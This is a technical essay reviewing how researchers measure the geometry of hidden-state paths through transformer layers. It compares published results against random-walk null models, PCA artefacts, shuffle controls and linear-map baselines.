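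A random walk would have produced the same result. If every sample takes its own independent steps, the variance of a coordinate grows in proportion to the number of steps l, and the correlation between successive points is √(l/(l+1)), the same formula as for the cosine. The correlation passes 0.8 at the second step. This is unsurprising even without a preferred coordinate system, because all layers share the same coordinates.

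*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) likewise cites the similarity of adjacent layers as its reason for treating the path as a nearly continuous dynamical system. The similarity is not evidence for that description, though the description may be convenient. A random path also doesn't need to have a rising cosine. If each step were perpendicular to the state and a fixed fraction of its length, the path could be just as random, but the cosine would not rise.

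### When 90° and √L are the wrong reference

Real steps between layers differ from those of an ideal random walk in length, direction and how normalisation changes them, and each difference shifts the values expected under the null.

In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) measured turning angles in BERT and eleven similar models, which read a whole text at once rather than predicting the next word. They counted angles below 80° as flat and angles above 100° as sharp. They also measured the length-to-chord ratio, the total length of the steps divided by the distance between the endpoints. This ratio differs from the line-shape score only in keeping the steps at their original lengths. For their null model, they generated 1,000 paths for each word, keeping the length of every step but giving it a random direction.

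The null ratios came out a little below √L. They ranged from 2.28 to 2.40 for 6 layers, where √6 is 2.45, and from 4.52 to 4.79 for 24 layers, where √24 is 4.90. The shortfall comes from the unequal steps. If the lengths are a(1) to a(L), the null value is

(a(1) + ... + a(L)) / √(a(1)² + ... + a(L)²),

which reaches √L only when all of them are equal. For the 12-layer DeBERTa the null ratio was 2.63, about what seven equal steps would produce, so a few long steps must have dominated the path. The line-shape score avoids this problem at the price of giving a negligible step as much weight as a huge one.

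Directions are a bigger problem. Di Sipio and colleagues found 25 flat and 20 sharp angles among 1,100 in the 12-layer BERT, where the null model gave none, and they conclude that chance cannot explain the bends. But their control appears not to account for anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to favour some directions over others, although they write that it does. For two versions of MiniLM, the null model produced 0.15 flat angles out of 500 and 0.34 out of 1,100, which are the counts one would expect if directions were spread evenly over 384 dimensions.

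Steps in a trained network may vary mainly along a few directions. If λ(1), λ(2) and so on are the shares of the variance along each principal direction, the dot product of two independent steps has a variance of about λ(1)² + λ(2)² + ... The reciprocal of this sum, the participation ratio, acts as the effective number of dimensions. With a participation ratio of 25, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.2, so about a fifth of turning angles would be flat and another fifth sharp, even though the steps are independent. A single outlier coordinate can have the same effect. If it held 23% of every step's squared length and its sign varied at random, the typical angle would be either 77° or 103°.

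*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the effect with a permutation test on angles, run separately at each layer. The fewer effective dimensions the states had, the wider the range of angles that arose by chance, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98 across models. In most models this range widened with depth, so a fixed reference of 90° was most misleading in the late layers, where the effect under study appeared.

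Normalisation can matter even more. BERT is a post-norm model, so each layer resets the state to roughly the same length, and a walk that drifts ever further from the origin is the wrong comparison. A better one stays on a sphere. Suppose that neighbouring states have cosine c, that states k layers apart have cosine c^k, and that the moves are otherwise random. Then

- the cosine of the turning angle is −(1 − c)/2;
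- the length-to-chord ratio is L · √((1 − c)/(1 − c^L)).

With c = 0.8 and 12 layers, the turning angles are near 96° and the ratio is 5.6, compared with 3.5 for the free walk. Di Sipio and colleagues measured a ratio of 5.29 in the 12-layer BERT and attributed the excess over their null model to curvature. The value 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows that an unstructured path can reach such a ratio if normalisation repeatedly returns the hidden state to the same length. Normalisation would not explain the flat angles. Uneven directions are the more likely trivial cause of those.

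### Why principal components draw smooth curves

Plots of depth paths usually show two or three principal components. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what such a plot looks like for a random walk. The paper is about the path of a network's weights during training, but the same mathematics applies to a random walk of hidden states across layers.

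In enough dimensions, the steps of a random walk are nearly perpendicular to each other. The states after s and t steps, where s is the smaller number, share only their first s steps, so if each step has length 1, their dot product is about s. This holds for every pair of states in every such walk. Since dot products determine a shape up to rotation, all high-dimensional random walks with equal steps have nearly the same shape, and PCA gives nearly the same picture of all of them.

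To find the picture, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein put the centred dot products into a matrix and computed its eigenvectors, which for a long walk are cosine waves. On component k, the position after t of n steps is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt/n).

The variance on component k is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, its share of the total is

6 / (π²k²),

which gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Sixty-six components hold about 99%, however many dimensions the space has.

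The first component moves steadily in one direction, while the second reverses halfway and returns to its starting value. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1. Other pairs form more complex Lissajous curves, the figures traced by a point that oscillates at different frequencies along two axes. Any of these curves could be mistaken for evidence of a process that moves through orderly stages.

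Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the prediction by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. On the first five components, the gap between the predicted and simulated curves was generally smaller than the width of the plotted line. The result also held when they drew the steps from an uneven distribution, and they argue that it holds for any distribution that has a mean of zero and varies in many more directions than there are steps. A LessWrong post, *the purposeful drunkard*, shows the effect appearing as the number of dimensions increases. A 5-dimensional walk still looks random on its top two components, but by 500 dimensions the walk looks directed.

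A transformer has far fewer than a thousand layers, but for 32 perpendicular steps of equal length, the exact shares of variance in the first two principal components are still 61% and 15%. A 32-layer random walk should therefore trace a smooth curve when plotted on these two components, which together hold about three quarters of the variance.

Departures from these shares are more informative than the curve itself. If the steps have a constant average direction, the first component follows this drift and the remaining ones behave like those of a walk without it, so the first share rises above 61%. A pull towards a centre has the opposite effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model it as

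x(t) = (1 − α) · x(t−1) + noise,

where α is the strength of the pull. Early on, the path behaves like a free walk. Once its distance from the centre reaches about 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the typical length of the noise, the pull and the noise balance. In high dimensions the path then wanders at this distance and practically never comes back to the centre. The variance is spread more evenly over the components, and at α = 1 the successive points are unrelated. This is the same kind of process as the walk on a sphere, with c = 1 − α.

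The discussion above applies to a single path or the average of many. When researchers pool the states of many tokens before applying PCA, independent random walks no longer produce a common curve, because each token moves in its own directions and the variance spreads out. A clean curve in a pooled plot therefore suggests that the tokens share part of their route. It does not show that the shared route is smooth, because tokens that all took the same random steps would also produce a clean curve.

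Neuroscientists met the problem earlier, in recordings of brain activity over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, comment on work by Shinn showing that PCA turns signals into oscillating components merely because they are smooth, or because they are shifted copies of one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the reason for the shifted copies. If neuron i produces the signal z with strength a(i) and a small time shift τ(i), its response is approximately

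a(i)·z(t) + a(i)·τ(i)·z′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA finds one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its derivative, although there is only one signal. In simulations reported in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, such shifts produce a horseshoe on the first two components. The same would happen across layers if many coordinates of the stream followed one rise and fall, some of them a layer or two ahead of the others.

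Processes that move through ordered stages can also produce a horseshoe, so the plot doesn't show whether the hidden states follow a structured path or a random walk.

### Why a random walk beats a layer shuffle

A popular control is to shuffle a path's states, repeat the measurement, and conclude that the order of the layers matters if the result changes. The order of a random walk matters in this sense too. In a walk of 32 steps of length 1, successive states are 1 apart. After shuffling, the average distance between neighbours is 3.1, and the average adjacent cosine drops from 0.95 to 0.67. On any test of smoothness, the original path would be far smoother than its shuffled versions, and the difference would be highly significant.

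Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer and counted how many full turns the direction of the resulting curve made. The average over all 4,096 coordinates was 10.74 turns. As a control, they shuffled the layers 1,000 times for each coordinate, and the average was about zero. They interpret the curves as unstable periodic orbits, which in dynamical systems are loops that a path follows for a while and then leaves.

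The coordinates of a random walk also trace loops when plotted against their rates of change. A coordinate rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so the curve tends to turn clockwise. Its direction changes by an average of 1/(4√2) of a full turn, or 64°, from one segment to the next. A path of 64 points has 62 such changes, so the expected total is about 11 turns. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and that the rate of change at each point is half the difference between the next value and the previous one.

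That is very close to 10.74. Part of the agreement may be luck, since Llama's steps vary in size. Even so, the comparison with shuffled layers gives no reason to prefer periodic orbits to a random walk.

The order of states also matters in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), which studies generation paths and shuffles the sentences of a model's reasoning. It measures how much the prediction of the next state improves over that of a single linear rule. The improvement was positive in the true order and negative after shuffling. This measure offers more protection against mistaking a random walk for structure. Shuffling would make a random walk less predictable too, but a random walk should show no improvement even in the true order, because predicting that the state stays where it is is already a linear rule.

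### What each null model can exclude

The table ranks six null models by how much evidence rejecting each one gives for an organised path, from least to most. The last column gives, for each model, something other than an organised path that would also lead to its rejection.

| Null model | What it leaves intact | Explanation it can exclude | What still beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled layers | The set of states | The states matter but not their order | A random walk |
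| Shuffled labels | Every path | A chance match between paths and labels | A single informative layer |
| Meaningless input | The trained network | The network does this with any tokens | One layer that reacts to word order |
| Untrained network | The architecture | Addition, normalisation and random weights suffice | Trained layers that write larger outputs |
| Fixed step distribution | The average and spread of the steps | The steps ignore the state | Layers that perform unrelated tasks |
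| Surrogate with a linear map | The best linear prediction and its errors | A linear rule acting on unevenly spread data | Any sufficiently nonlinear layer |

The order is not strict, because the models test different claims. Shuffling labels is the right control for the claim that paths predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. It is useless for claims about shape, because it leaves every path unchanged. A related control breaks the link between two measurements of the same token. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tests whether tokens move towards crowded regions of the space by pairing each token's step with the direction of increasing density at another token's position. Any tendency that all tokens share remains after this swap, so it cancels out when the real and swapped pairings are compared.

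To create meaningless input, Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled the tokens of each text, leaving only the start-of-sequence marker in place. This keeps the text's real words, so any pattern that survives may come from the vocabulary rather than from how the network processes input in general. Random tokens would be a stricter test.

An untrained network is the natural control for effects of the architecture, and it can give quite different values from a trained one. Aubry and colleagues report an average line-shape score of 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained ones. But the comparison depends on the initial weights, since larger weights produce larger steps. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* addresses this by using more than one initialisation scheme. Training also changes many things at once. For example, it creates outlier coordinates, which can align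 all the steps without organising the path in any interesting sense.

A random walk fitted to the data draws each step from a fixed distribution, whatever the current state. Quemy uses three versions. Null A gives each layer its own average step and a separate spread for each coordinate, null B uses one distribution for all layers, and null C adds correlations between coordinates to null A. The choice of null affects the result. A model that predicted each step from the current state while treating the noise in each coordinate as independent described new tokens better than nulls A and B at all twelve layer transitions, but worse than null C at three of them.

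The surrogate with a linear map is the most demanding of the six. It moves each token according to the best linear prediction, then adds the prediction error from another token chosen at random. Quemy built it to test whether steps that look nonlinear in a reduced space really are, and it reproduced most of the apparent nonlinearity.

A similar dispute in neuroscience suggests starting with the stricter controls. Researchers who reported that the activity of motor neurons rotates during arm movements defended the finding with shuffled data. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts that Michaels and colleagues then found that a model without rotational dynamics also produced rotations, and that the original shuffles did not distinguish the two cases. They proposed a shuffle that preserves the correlations between neurons. Later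 researchers objected that the earlier procedures destroyed the data, and introduced an even more complex one.

### Reordering the steps

Shuffling a path's states creates large jumps that no layer made. A stricter test shuffles the steps between states instead, keeping each step's length and direction. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the new path still starts at the same embedding and ends at the same last state, but it takes a different route between them.

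The staircase in the two-dimensional example had the steps (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with an average turning angle of 90°. The other possible orders, (0, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 2), also lead from (1, 0) to (3, 4), but each has one turn of 0° and one of 90°, an average of 45°. The staircase turns more than either alternative, but with only three possible orders, this could easily be chance. Thirty-two different steps have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so a researcher would compare the real path with a random sample of a few thousand.

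Randomly reordering the steps doesn't change the line-shape score or the length-to-chord ratio, so the test applies only to the turning angles, the intermediate states and the curve on the principal components. For turning angles, the expected cosine between neighbouring steps after reordering is known in advance, because it equals the average over all pairs of steps. If 32 steps have a line-shape score of 4.2, this average is 0.025. A clearly higher cosine between neighbouring steps in the original order would mean that the path tends to keep its direction from layer to layer, while a lower one would mean that layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer did.

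For a random walk with identically distributed steps, every order of the steps is equally likely, so the test would detect structure only as often as its significance level allows. The test would also detect no structure in the imagined network whose layers perform unrelated tasks, because that network's steps all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, so every order gives the same angles.

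In real models, steps often get longer with depth, so moving a late step to the start of the path would change the intermediate states simply because the step is long. Scaling every step to length one first, as the line-shape score does, removes this problem. Thousands of tokens also pass through the same few dozen layers, so they are not independent evidence about the order of those layers. A researcher should therefore apply each reordering to all tokens at once. Otherwise, a chance resemblance between two neighbouring layers could look highly significant just because every token shows it.

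Even a clear result would describe only the geometry of the path, not the computation that produces it. Running the layers themselves in a different order is a separate experiment, because each layer would then receive a different state and compute a different step.

Nobody appears to have published the test for depth paths. The null model of Di Sipio and colleagues preserves the lengths of the steps but not their directions or the final state. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It studies Huginn and Ouro, two models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and follows their scores for the four options of a multiple-choice question. Each pass changes the four scores, and the paper examines whether the leading option stays in the lead. For comparison, it assigns the four changes to the options in all 24 possible ways, which preserves their size and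 spread exactly. In Huginn, the leading option kept its lead less often than under this reassignment, while in Ouro the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The test rearranges the changes within each pass but does not reorder the passes, and the separate reassignments do not combine into a path the model could have taken.

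## The length, straightness and dimension of measured paths

Researchers have measured the length and straightness of hidden-state paths and how many dimensions they span. The results are easy to misread because they depend on the model's depth, which states are included and whether the states are normalised first.

### Between a straight line and a random walk

Aubry and colleagues measured line-shape scores for more than 30 language models on 1,200 benchmark prompts. The scores average 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained ones. The random-walk value is √L, where L is the number of layers. It averages 5.8 over the 54 models they list, which have between 12 and 80 layers. Trained paths therefore score about a quarter lower than random walks, and untrained ones about an eighth higher. This comparison is rough because the two averages may not cover exactly these 54 models, and the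 scores of individual models appear only as points on a plot.

Twenty of the 54 models have 32 layers. At that depth, the average for trained models corresponds to a cosine of 0.025 between steps, as in the earlier example. If every step had length 1, the path would end 7.5 units from its start, compared with 5.7 for a random walk and 32 for a straight line. The paths are therefore much closer to a random walk than to a line, although Aubry and colleagues describe them as considerably linear. They are also less straight than the paths in residual networks for image recognition, for which they report scores between 2 and 3.

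Training seems to straighten the paths. Aubry and colleagues also measured Pythia 12B, a 36-layer model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They used windows of 11 layers centred on layers 5, 15 and 30, and the score fell during training in all three.

These windows matter because the scores for whole paths have a complication at the end. Aubry and colleagues take the last state after the model's final normalisation, which can change its length a great deal. The line-shape score gives this last jump the same weight as every other step. Consider a 32-layer random walk that starts from a short embedding. If the final normalisation makes the state much longer, the last step points the same way as the sum of the others, and the score is

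32 / (√31 + 1) = 4.9.

If it makes the state much shorter, the last step points backwards, and the score is

32 / (√31 − 1) = 7.0.

The same random walk can therefore score from 4.9 to 7.0, depending on how the final normalisation changes its length. A backward last step could explain why untrained models score above √L. The trained average is below the whole range, so trained paths are still straighter than a random walk, but by an uncertain amount. A score of 4.25 would require an average cosine of 0.012 among the first 31 steps if the last step points forwards, and 0.045 if it points backwards. Sarfati and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the final normalisation out of their paths.

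Aubry and colleagues also plot the paths of all tokens in the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". In Llama-3 70B and two other models, each token moves outwards in its own direction, which they take as further evidence of linearity. However, they fitted the principal components to the last layer's states alone, which makes even a random walk look straight. In many dimensions, the last state of a random walk overlaps equally with each of its own steps and hardly at all with the steps of other walks, so the walk moves by the same amount at every layer along any axis built from the last states. Ten independent random walks would appear as ten straight rays. The parabola described earlier appears only when PCA includes the states from all layers.

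### Growing states and coupled layers

In most of the trained models that Aubry and colleagues examined, the length of the state grows roughly exponentially with depth. They test this by measuring how much the logarithm of the ratio between successive states' lengths varies from layer to layer. It would be constant if growth were exactly exponential. In untrained models, the steps have nearly equal lengths. Early in Pythia 12B's training, the length levels off with depth like a logarithm, but later it grows almost exponentially, particularly between layers 5 and 20.

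A hidden state's length can grow exponentially even if the directions of the steps are not organised. Suppose every step is perpendicular to the state and 30% as long as the state. The state's length then grows by a factor of √1.09 per layer, or about fourfold over 32 layers, even if the directions are otherwise random. The line-shape score ignores the lengths of the steps, so growth and straightness are separate findings.

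In a pre-norm model, a longer state does not by itself cause a longer step. If a trained model's steps grow in proportion to its state, training must have made the later layers produce larger outputs, or turned the states towards directions that lead to larger outputs.

Aubry and colleagues look for the source of both regularities in the layers' Jacobians. A singular value decomposition splits a Jacobian into pairs of directions, one at the input and one at the output, with a strength for each pair. Two layers are coupled if the leading pairs of one also describe the other. Layers in untrained models are not coupled. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling rises throughout training and becomes strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, average coupling accounts for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, more than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width of the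 stream.

This correlation does not show that coupling makes models better. The models come from different organisations and differ in data and training, either of which could affect both quantities. In small image transformers, coupling correlates even more strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.93), but the data points are successive checkpoints from three training runs. Coupling and accuracy both rise during a run, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

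To explain the shape of the paths, Aubry and colleagues approximate each layer by

h(l+1) ≈ (I + J) · h(l),

where J is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. If all layers share the same J and the embedding lies along one of its eigenvectors, the path is a straight line of exponentially growing length. Normalisation undermines this argument. Multiplying J by the state gives the effect of making the state slightly longer, and that effect is zero for a pre-norm attention block. It is only nearly zero for the MLP block, which receives the sum of the state and the attention output. The formula therefore predicts that the state hardly moves. Coupling, growth and straightening do all appear during training, but this derivation does not explain why.

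### Turning angles in short prompts

A more recent paper reports much straighter paths. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers, on 150 short prompts in five groups. They averaged the states of all tokens in a prompt at each layer, so their paths belong to whole prompts instead of single tokens. They then measured five things:

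- the total length of the steps;
- the average turning angle, which they call curvature;
- the adjacent cosine;
- the cosine between two wordings of the same prompt;
- a convergence index, which is the average distance from a category's members to everything outside the category, minus the average distance between its members.

The turning angles differed a good deal between the groups. In degrees, the averages were:

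| Prompts | Example | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | "a small cat" | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Words from one category | "eagle" | 29° | 31° | 28° |
| Ambiguous words | "river bank" | 33° | 35° | 32° |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 35° | 37° | 33° |
| Multi-step reasoning | "A is greater than B. B is greater than C..." | 45° | 48° | 41° |

The paper's text gives slightly lower values for the analogies. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the turning angle measures how much computation a prompt requires. Another possible explanation is prompt length, since a reasoning prompt has many more words to average over than "a cat".

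Pandey and colleagues also find that the convergence index for animals, vehicles and emotions starts near zero and peaks late in the network, at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With shuffled category labels, it stays at 0.02 or 0.03. When an ambiguous word such as "bank" appears in two sentences with different meanings, the distance between its two representations grows about fivefold through the layers. The adjacent cosine in GPT-2 is low in the first quarter of the layers (0.35 to 0.55), higher in the middle half (0.70 to 0.85) and somewhat lower in the last quarter (0.60 to 0.70). They find the same pattern in all three models and call the phases encoding, elaboration and output preparation.

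The turning angles are hard to reconcile with the line-shape scores reported by Aubry and colleagues. If the turning angle alone determines how long a path keeps its direction, the cosine between steps k layers apart is the kth power of the cosine between neighbouring steps. The angles in the table would then give line-shape scores between 1.1 and 2.2, or between a fifth and a half of √L for these models. The trained models of Aubry and colleagues average about three quarters of √L. A path could combine small turns with a high score by curling back on itself, but Pandey and colleagues do not report such curling.

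Averaging over tokens might account for part of the difference. It preserves what the tokens have in common and shrinks the rest, so the averaged path is straighter if the shared movement is straighter. One very long state can also dominate the average. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, discussed below, guards against this by discarding the first 16 positions of every text and any later token whose state is more than eight times as long as the median. Pandey and colleagues say their prompts have 5 to 15 tokens, so the same rule would have discarded every token they used.

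Two sets of figures in the paper also conflict. Along a straight path, the state's direction from the origin can change by at most 180°, and each bend can add at most its own turning angle. The path of a reworded prompt in GPT-2 has 11 bends averaging 18°, so the direction can change by at most about 375° in total. But the cosines between adjacent layers reported for GPT-2 imply a total change of about 500°, even at the top of each range. Both sets of figures can be right only if the reworded prompts had much higher cosines than the paper reports for the model.

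The results for ambiguous words raise more serious doubts. The text gives a factor of 5.6 for the growth in distance in GPT-2, but the distances it reports, 0.11 and 0.67, give 6.1. The caption of the corresponding figure has 0.103 and 0.666, a factor of 6.5, and attributes this factor to "mock data". The ratio for TinyLlama is also puzzling, because this model doesn't add a position vector to its embeddings. The word "bank" therefore has the same embedding in both sentences, so the initial distance would be zero and the ratio undefined. If the comparison instead used averages over whole sentences, different surrounding words would contribute to the distance from the start.

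Pandey and colleagues' controls add little support for their claims. When they shuffled the layers, the steady rise in convergence and separation disappeared, but shuffling destroys any steady rise, including that of a random walk. They also repeated their plots with several projection methods to confirm the three phases, but the adjacent cosine does not depend on any projection, so changing the projection does not test it. The phase boundaries are defined as a quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so they necessarily agree across models.

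In their untrained networks, the adjacent cosine was above 0.92 at every layer. If each step is perpendicular to the state, this means only that the step is less than 43% of the state's length, a ratio that depends on the size of the initial weights. The shuffled labels are a better control, and they support the claim that related words cluster in late layers. But one can measure such clustering separately at each layer. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the clusters are attractors. To show this, they would have to disturb a state and see whether it returns.

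Pandey and colleagues report that collecting the hidden states took less than four hours on one consumer graphics card, so repeating the study would take little compute. Until someone repeats it, its numbers are weak evidence about the shape of paths.

### Documents as moving clouds

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* follows whole documents through the layers. At each layer, the states of a document's tokens form a cloud of points, which the paper summarises by two numbers. Let δ be the difference between the document's average state and the average over all other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix of the document's states around their own average. Then

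u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²),

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first number, document distinguishability, is large if the document's cloud lies far from the others relative to its own spread. The second, document dimension, is the participation ratio of the cloud, its effective number of dimensions.

Neither number changes if one rotates or rescales the whole space, so models of different widths can appear on the same diagram. A document traces a path across the diagram as it passes through the layers. Each point on the path summarizes the document's tokens at one layer, so many different token movements could produce the same path.

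The study used 96 long documents (books, research papers and government reports) and eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all eight models, distinguishability rises quickly in the early layers and then slowly, while dimension increases slightly and then declines. The typical path enters a small central region about a tenth of the way through the network and stays there. The representative end point is u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, although the models have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. At this point, two tokens from the same document have an average cosine of only about 0.09 after the other documents' average is subtracted.

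The trained models' positions in the later layers typically differ by a factor of 1.2. The researchers also made untrained networks with the same architectures by replacing the weights inside the blocks with random numbers and keeping the trained embeddings. For these networks, the typical factor is between 1.9 and 24, depending on how the initial weights are drawn. Of 156 such networks, 58 ended in a region where each document's tokens bunch together and vary in few directions, 90 ended in a region where documents are hard to tell apart and tokens vary in many directions, and eight ended in the central region. Small initial weights mostly led to the first outcome and large ones to the second. A study that tries only one size of initial weights may therefore find almost any contrast with trained models.

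The trained models fall in the central region by construction, because the researchers drew its boundaries around those models' states. The closeness of the eight models to one another is more informative, but a ninth model, Pythia-1.4B, does not fit the pattern. It settles at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, less than a quarter of the typical dimension for the others, so a dimension near 117 is not a general property of trained language models. Pythia-1.4B was given only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, compared with 16,384 for the others, which could partly explain the difference.

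Estimates of dimension also depend on what they are used for. Sarfati and colleagues found that about 256 of the 1,024 directions at each layer were enough to recover most of GPT-2 medium's predictions. That count includes weak directions that affect the predictions, while the participation ratio gives weak directions little weight. Their estimate also covers variation across many texts, rather than within a single text as the document dimension does.

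The paper also fits an equation of motion to the paths on the diagram:

next move = α · previous move + F(position) + noise.

The coefficient α measures how much a path keeps its direction. It is 0.29 for the untrained networks and about zero for the trained ones. In trained models, F weakly pulls paths towards the central point, and differences between paths shrink by about 1% per layer. The noise is typically about twice as strong as the pull. These estimates come from comparing different documents and models, so they do not show what would happen if a state were disturbed.

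Pythia-1.4B also shows that a position on the diagram is hard to interpret without knowing how the path is moving, because an untrained path can pass through the region where trained paths stay. Before any training, 89% of the model's late-layer states are already in the central region. They are outside it at most of the early points in training, and the large majority return between training steps 256 and 512, while α falls from about 0.5 to nearly zero.

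### Are untrained paths straight?

The positive α of the untrained networks appears to contradict Aubry and colleagues' finding that untrained paths are less straight than trained ones. The contrast is strongest in untrained Pythia-1.4B. In the second half of its layers, the average cosine between successive moves on the phase diagram is 0.99, so the path there is almost perfectly straight.

The two results can both be right because one describes the paths of individual tokens and the other describes the path of a summary of each document's tokens. Suppose that an untrained network adds an independent random vector to every token at every layer. No token keeps moving in the same direction, and the line-shape score is √L. But each document's cloud of tokens spreads evenly in all directions, so its dimension keeps rising, its distinguishability keeps falling, and the document moves steadily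 towards one corner of the diagram.

Untrained paths can look straight for another reason. Tokens may share part of their route even in an untrained network. In the extreme case, they all take the same random sequence of steps, and the state of token i is

h_i(l) = h_i(0) + s(1) + ... + s(l).

The differences between tokens then never change, so the paths are exactly parallel. Each path is still a random walk, and over 32 layers it is less straight than the average trained path.

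On a plot, however, these paths could look straight. A common method is to project all states onto the leading singular vectors of the last layer's states, as Sarfati and colleagues did for trained models. If the shared movement is large, the first of these vectors points along the sum of all the steps. In many dimensions, each step is nearly perpendicular to the others and contributes equally to this sum, so each of L unit steps moves every token about 1/√L along the first axis. The shared steps hardly show on the other axes. The plot would therefore show straight, parallel lines, one for each token, even though the steps are nearly at right angles to one another.

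Untrained paths can therefore be straight and parallel in a projection but less straight than trained paths in the full space. Real untrained networks cannot move every token by exactly the same step, because that would leave both coordinates of the phase diagram unchanged, and most of the 156 untrained networks drifted a long way. Their tokens might still have part of each step in common, and the share of common movement defined earlier would measure how much.

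### Raw and normalised states

Some researchers measure residual stream states as they are, and others first scale every state to the same length. The choice has surprisingly large effects. The random walk in the table starts at the origin and takes unit steps, and the measurements cover its states after steps 1 through 32.

| Measure | Raw states | States scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of state in the random walk | Grows from 1 to 5.7 | Always 1 |
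| Adjacent cosine | Rises from 0.71 to 0.98 | The same |
| Length of step in the random walk | Always 1 | Falls from 0.77 to 0.18 |
| Turning angle in the random walk | 90° | Falls from 97° to just over 90° |
| Line-shape score of the random walk | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Line-shape score of a straight path away from the origin | 1 | Undefined, as the state no longer moves |
| Convergence index | Grows in proportion to the states, even if their arrangement stays the same | Depends only on directions |
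| Document distinguishability and dimension | Long states have more influence | All tokens have the same influence |

The line-shape score changes so much because normalisation adds a small backward component to every step. When a step lengthens the raw state, scaling the state back to length 1 shrinks the contributions of earlier layers. The cosine between any two of the new steps is therefore slightly negative, but no lower than about −0.12. These values add up over hundreds of pairs, and for a long random walk the score approaches √(2L). With L = 32, a normalised path with a score of 7 is slightly straighter than a normalised random walk, but it would look less straight if compared with √32, the value for an unnormalised walk.

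Normalising the states can change which layers seem to contribute most to total path length. If the states grow exponentially across layers, the late layers account for most of the raw length. After normalisation, a layer adds length only by changing the state's direction, so the early layers can contribute the most.

Whether to use raw or normalised states depends on the purpose. The steps between raw states are what the layers added to the residual stream. Normalised states are closer to the next block's input, apart from the learned gains, and to what the model uses for its prediction. The exponential growth that Aubry and colleagues found is visible only in the raw states. Pandey and colleagues were right to normalise before computing the convergence index, because growing states would otherwise have raised it with depth.

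## Whether the next layer's state can be predicted from the current one

To test whether hidden states follow a rule from one layer to the next, researchers have fitted candidate rules to the states of many tokens and checked how well they predict the next layer's states. Most start with a linear map, which multiplies the state by a matrix, or an affine map, which also adds a constant vector.

### Linear maps between layers

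Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used least squares to fit a matrix for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. Each matrix predicts a token's state at the later layer from its state at the earlier one. They fitted the matrices on one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 other sentences. Throughout both models, the matrices came closer to the later state than the identity map, which leaves the state unchanged. They also used the matrices to map GPT-2's early states to the last layer and read off the most probable token. This token matched the model's final prediction in 28% to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, the matrices beat the identity map by more than 20% on this test.

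The identity map is a weak baseline, however. If every token's state shifts by the same vector at some layer, the identity map captures none of that shift, while a matrix can reproduce it if the states have a large component in common. Part of the matrix's advantage could therefore come from fitting the average shift, which does not depend on the individual token's state.

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported a linearity score of about 0.99 for adjacent layers in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. The score is the share of the variance in the next layer's states that the best linear map from the current layer's states explains, after subtracting the average from each set of states.

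The addition in each layer accounts for much of this. Predicting the next state as A·h + b is the same as predicting the step as (A − I)·h + b, and both predictions miss by the same vector. The two scores differ only in what they divide the error by:

1 − R²(state) = (1 − R²(step)) · var(step) / var(next state),

where R² is the share of variance explained and var is the total variance over tokens. In a random walk, no map predicts the steps, so R²(step) is 0. Yet R²(state) for the 31st step is 30/31, or 0.97. A score of 0.99 requires only that the steps be about a tenth as long as the states once the averages are gone.

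Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity dropped considerably when they scored the steps between layers instead of the states. They attribute the near-perfect score for states partly to how little each block adds. They also found that this score falls gradually during pretraining. Under the formula, it could fall because the steps become less linear or merely because they become longer relative to the states.

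They also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the adjacent cosine towards 1. The linearity score went down, although shorter steps should raise it. They suspect that the models compensated for the similarity of neighbouring layers with more nonlinear processing. A simpler explanation may be that a model can raise the cosine by adding the same long vector to every token's hidden state. This doesn't affect the linearity score, which is calculated after subtracting the average.

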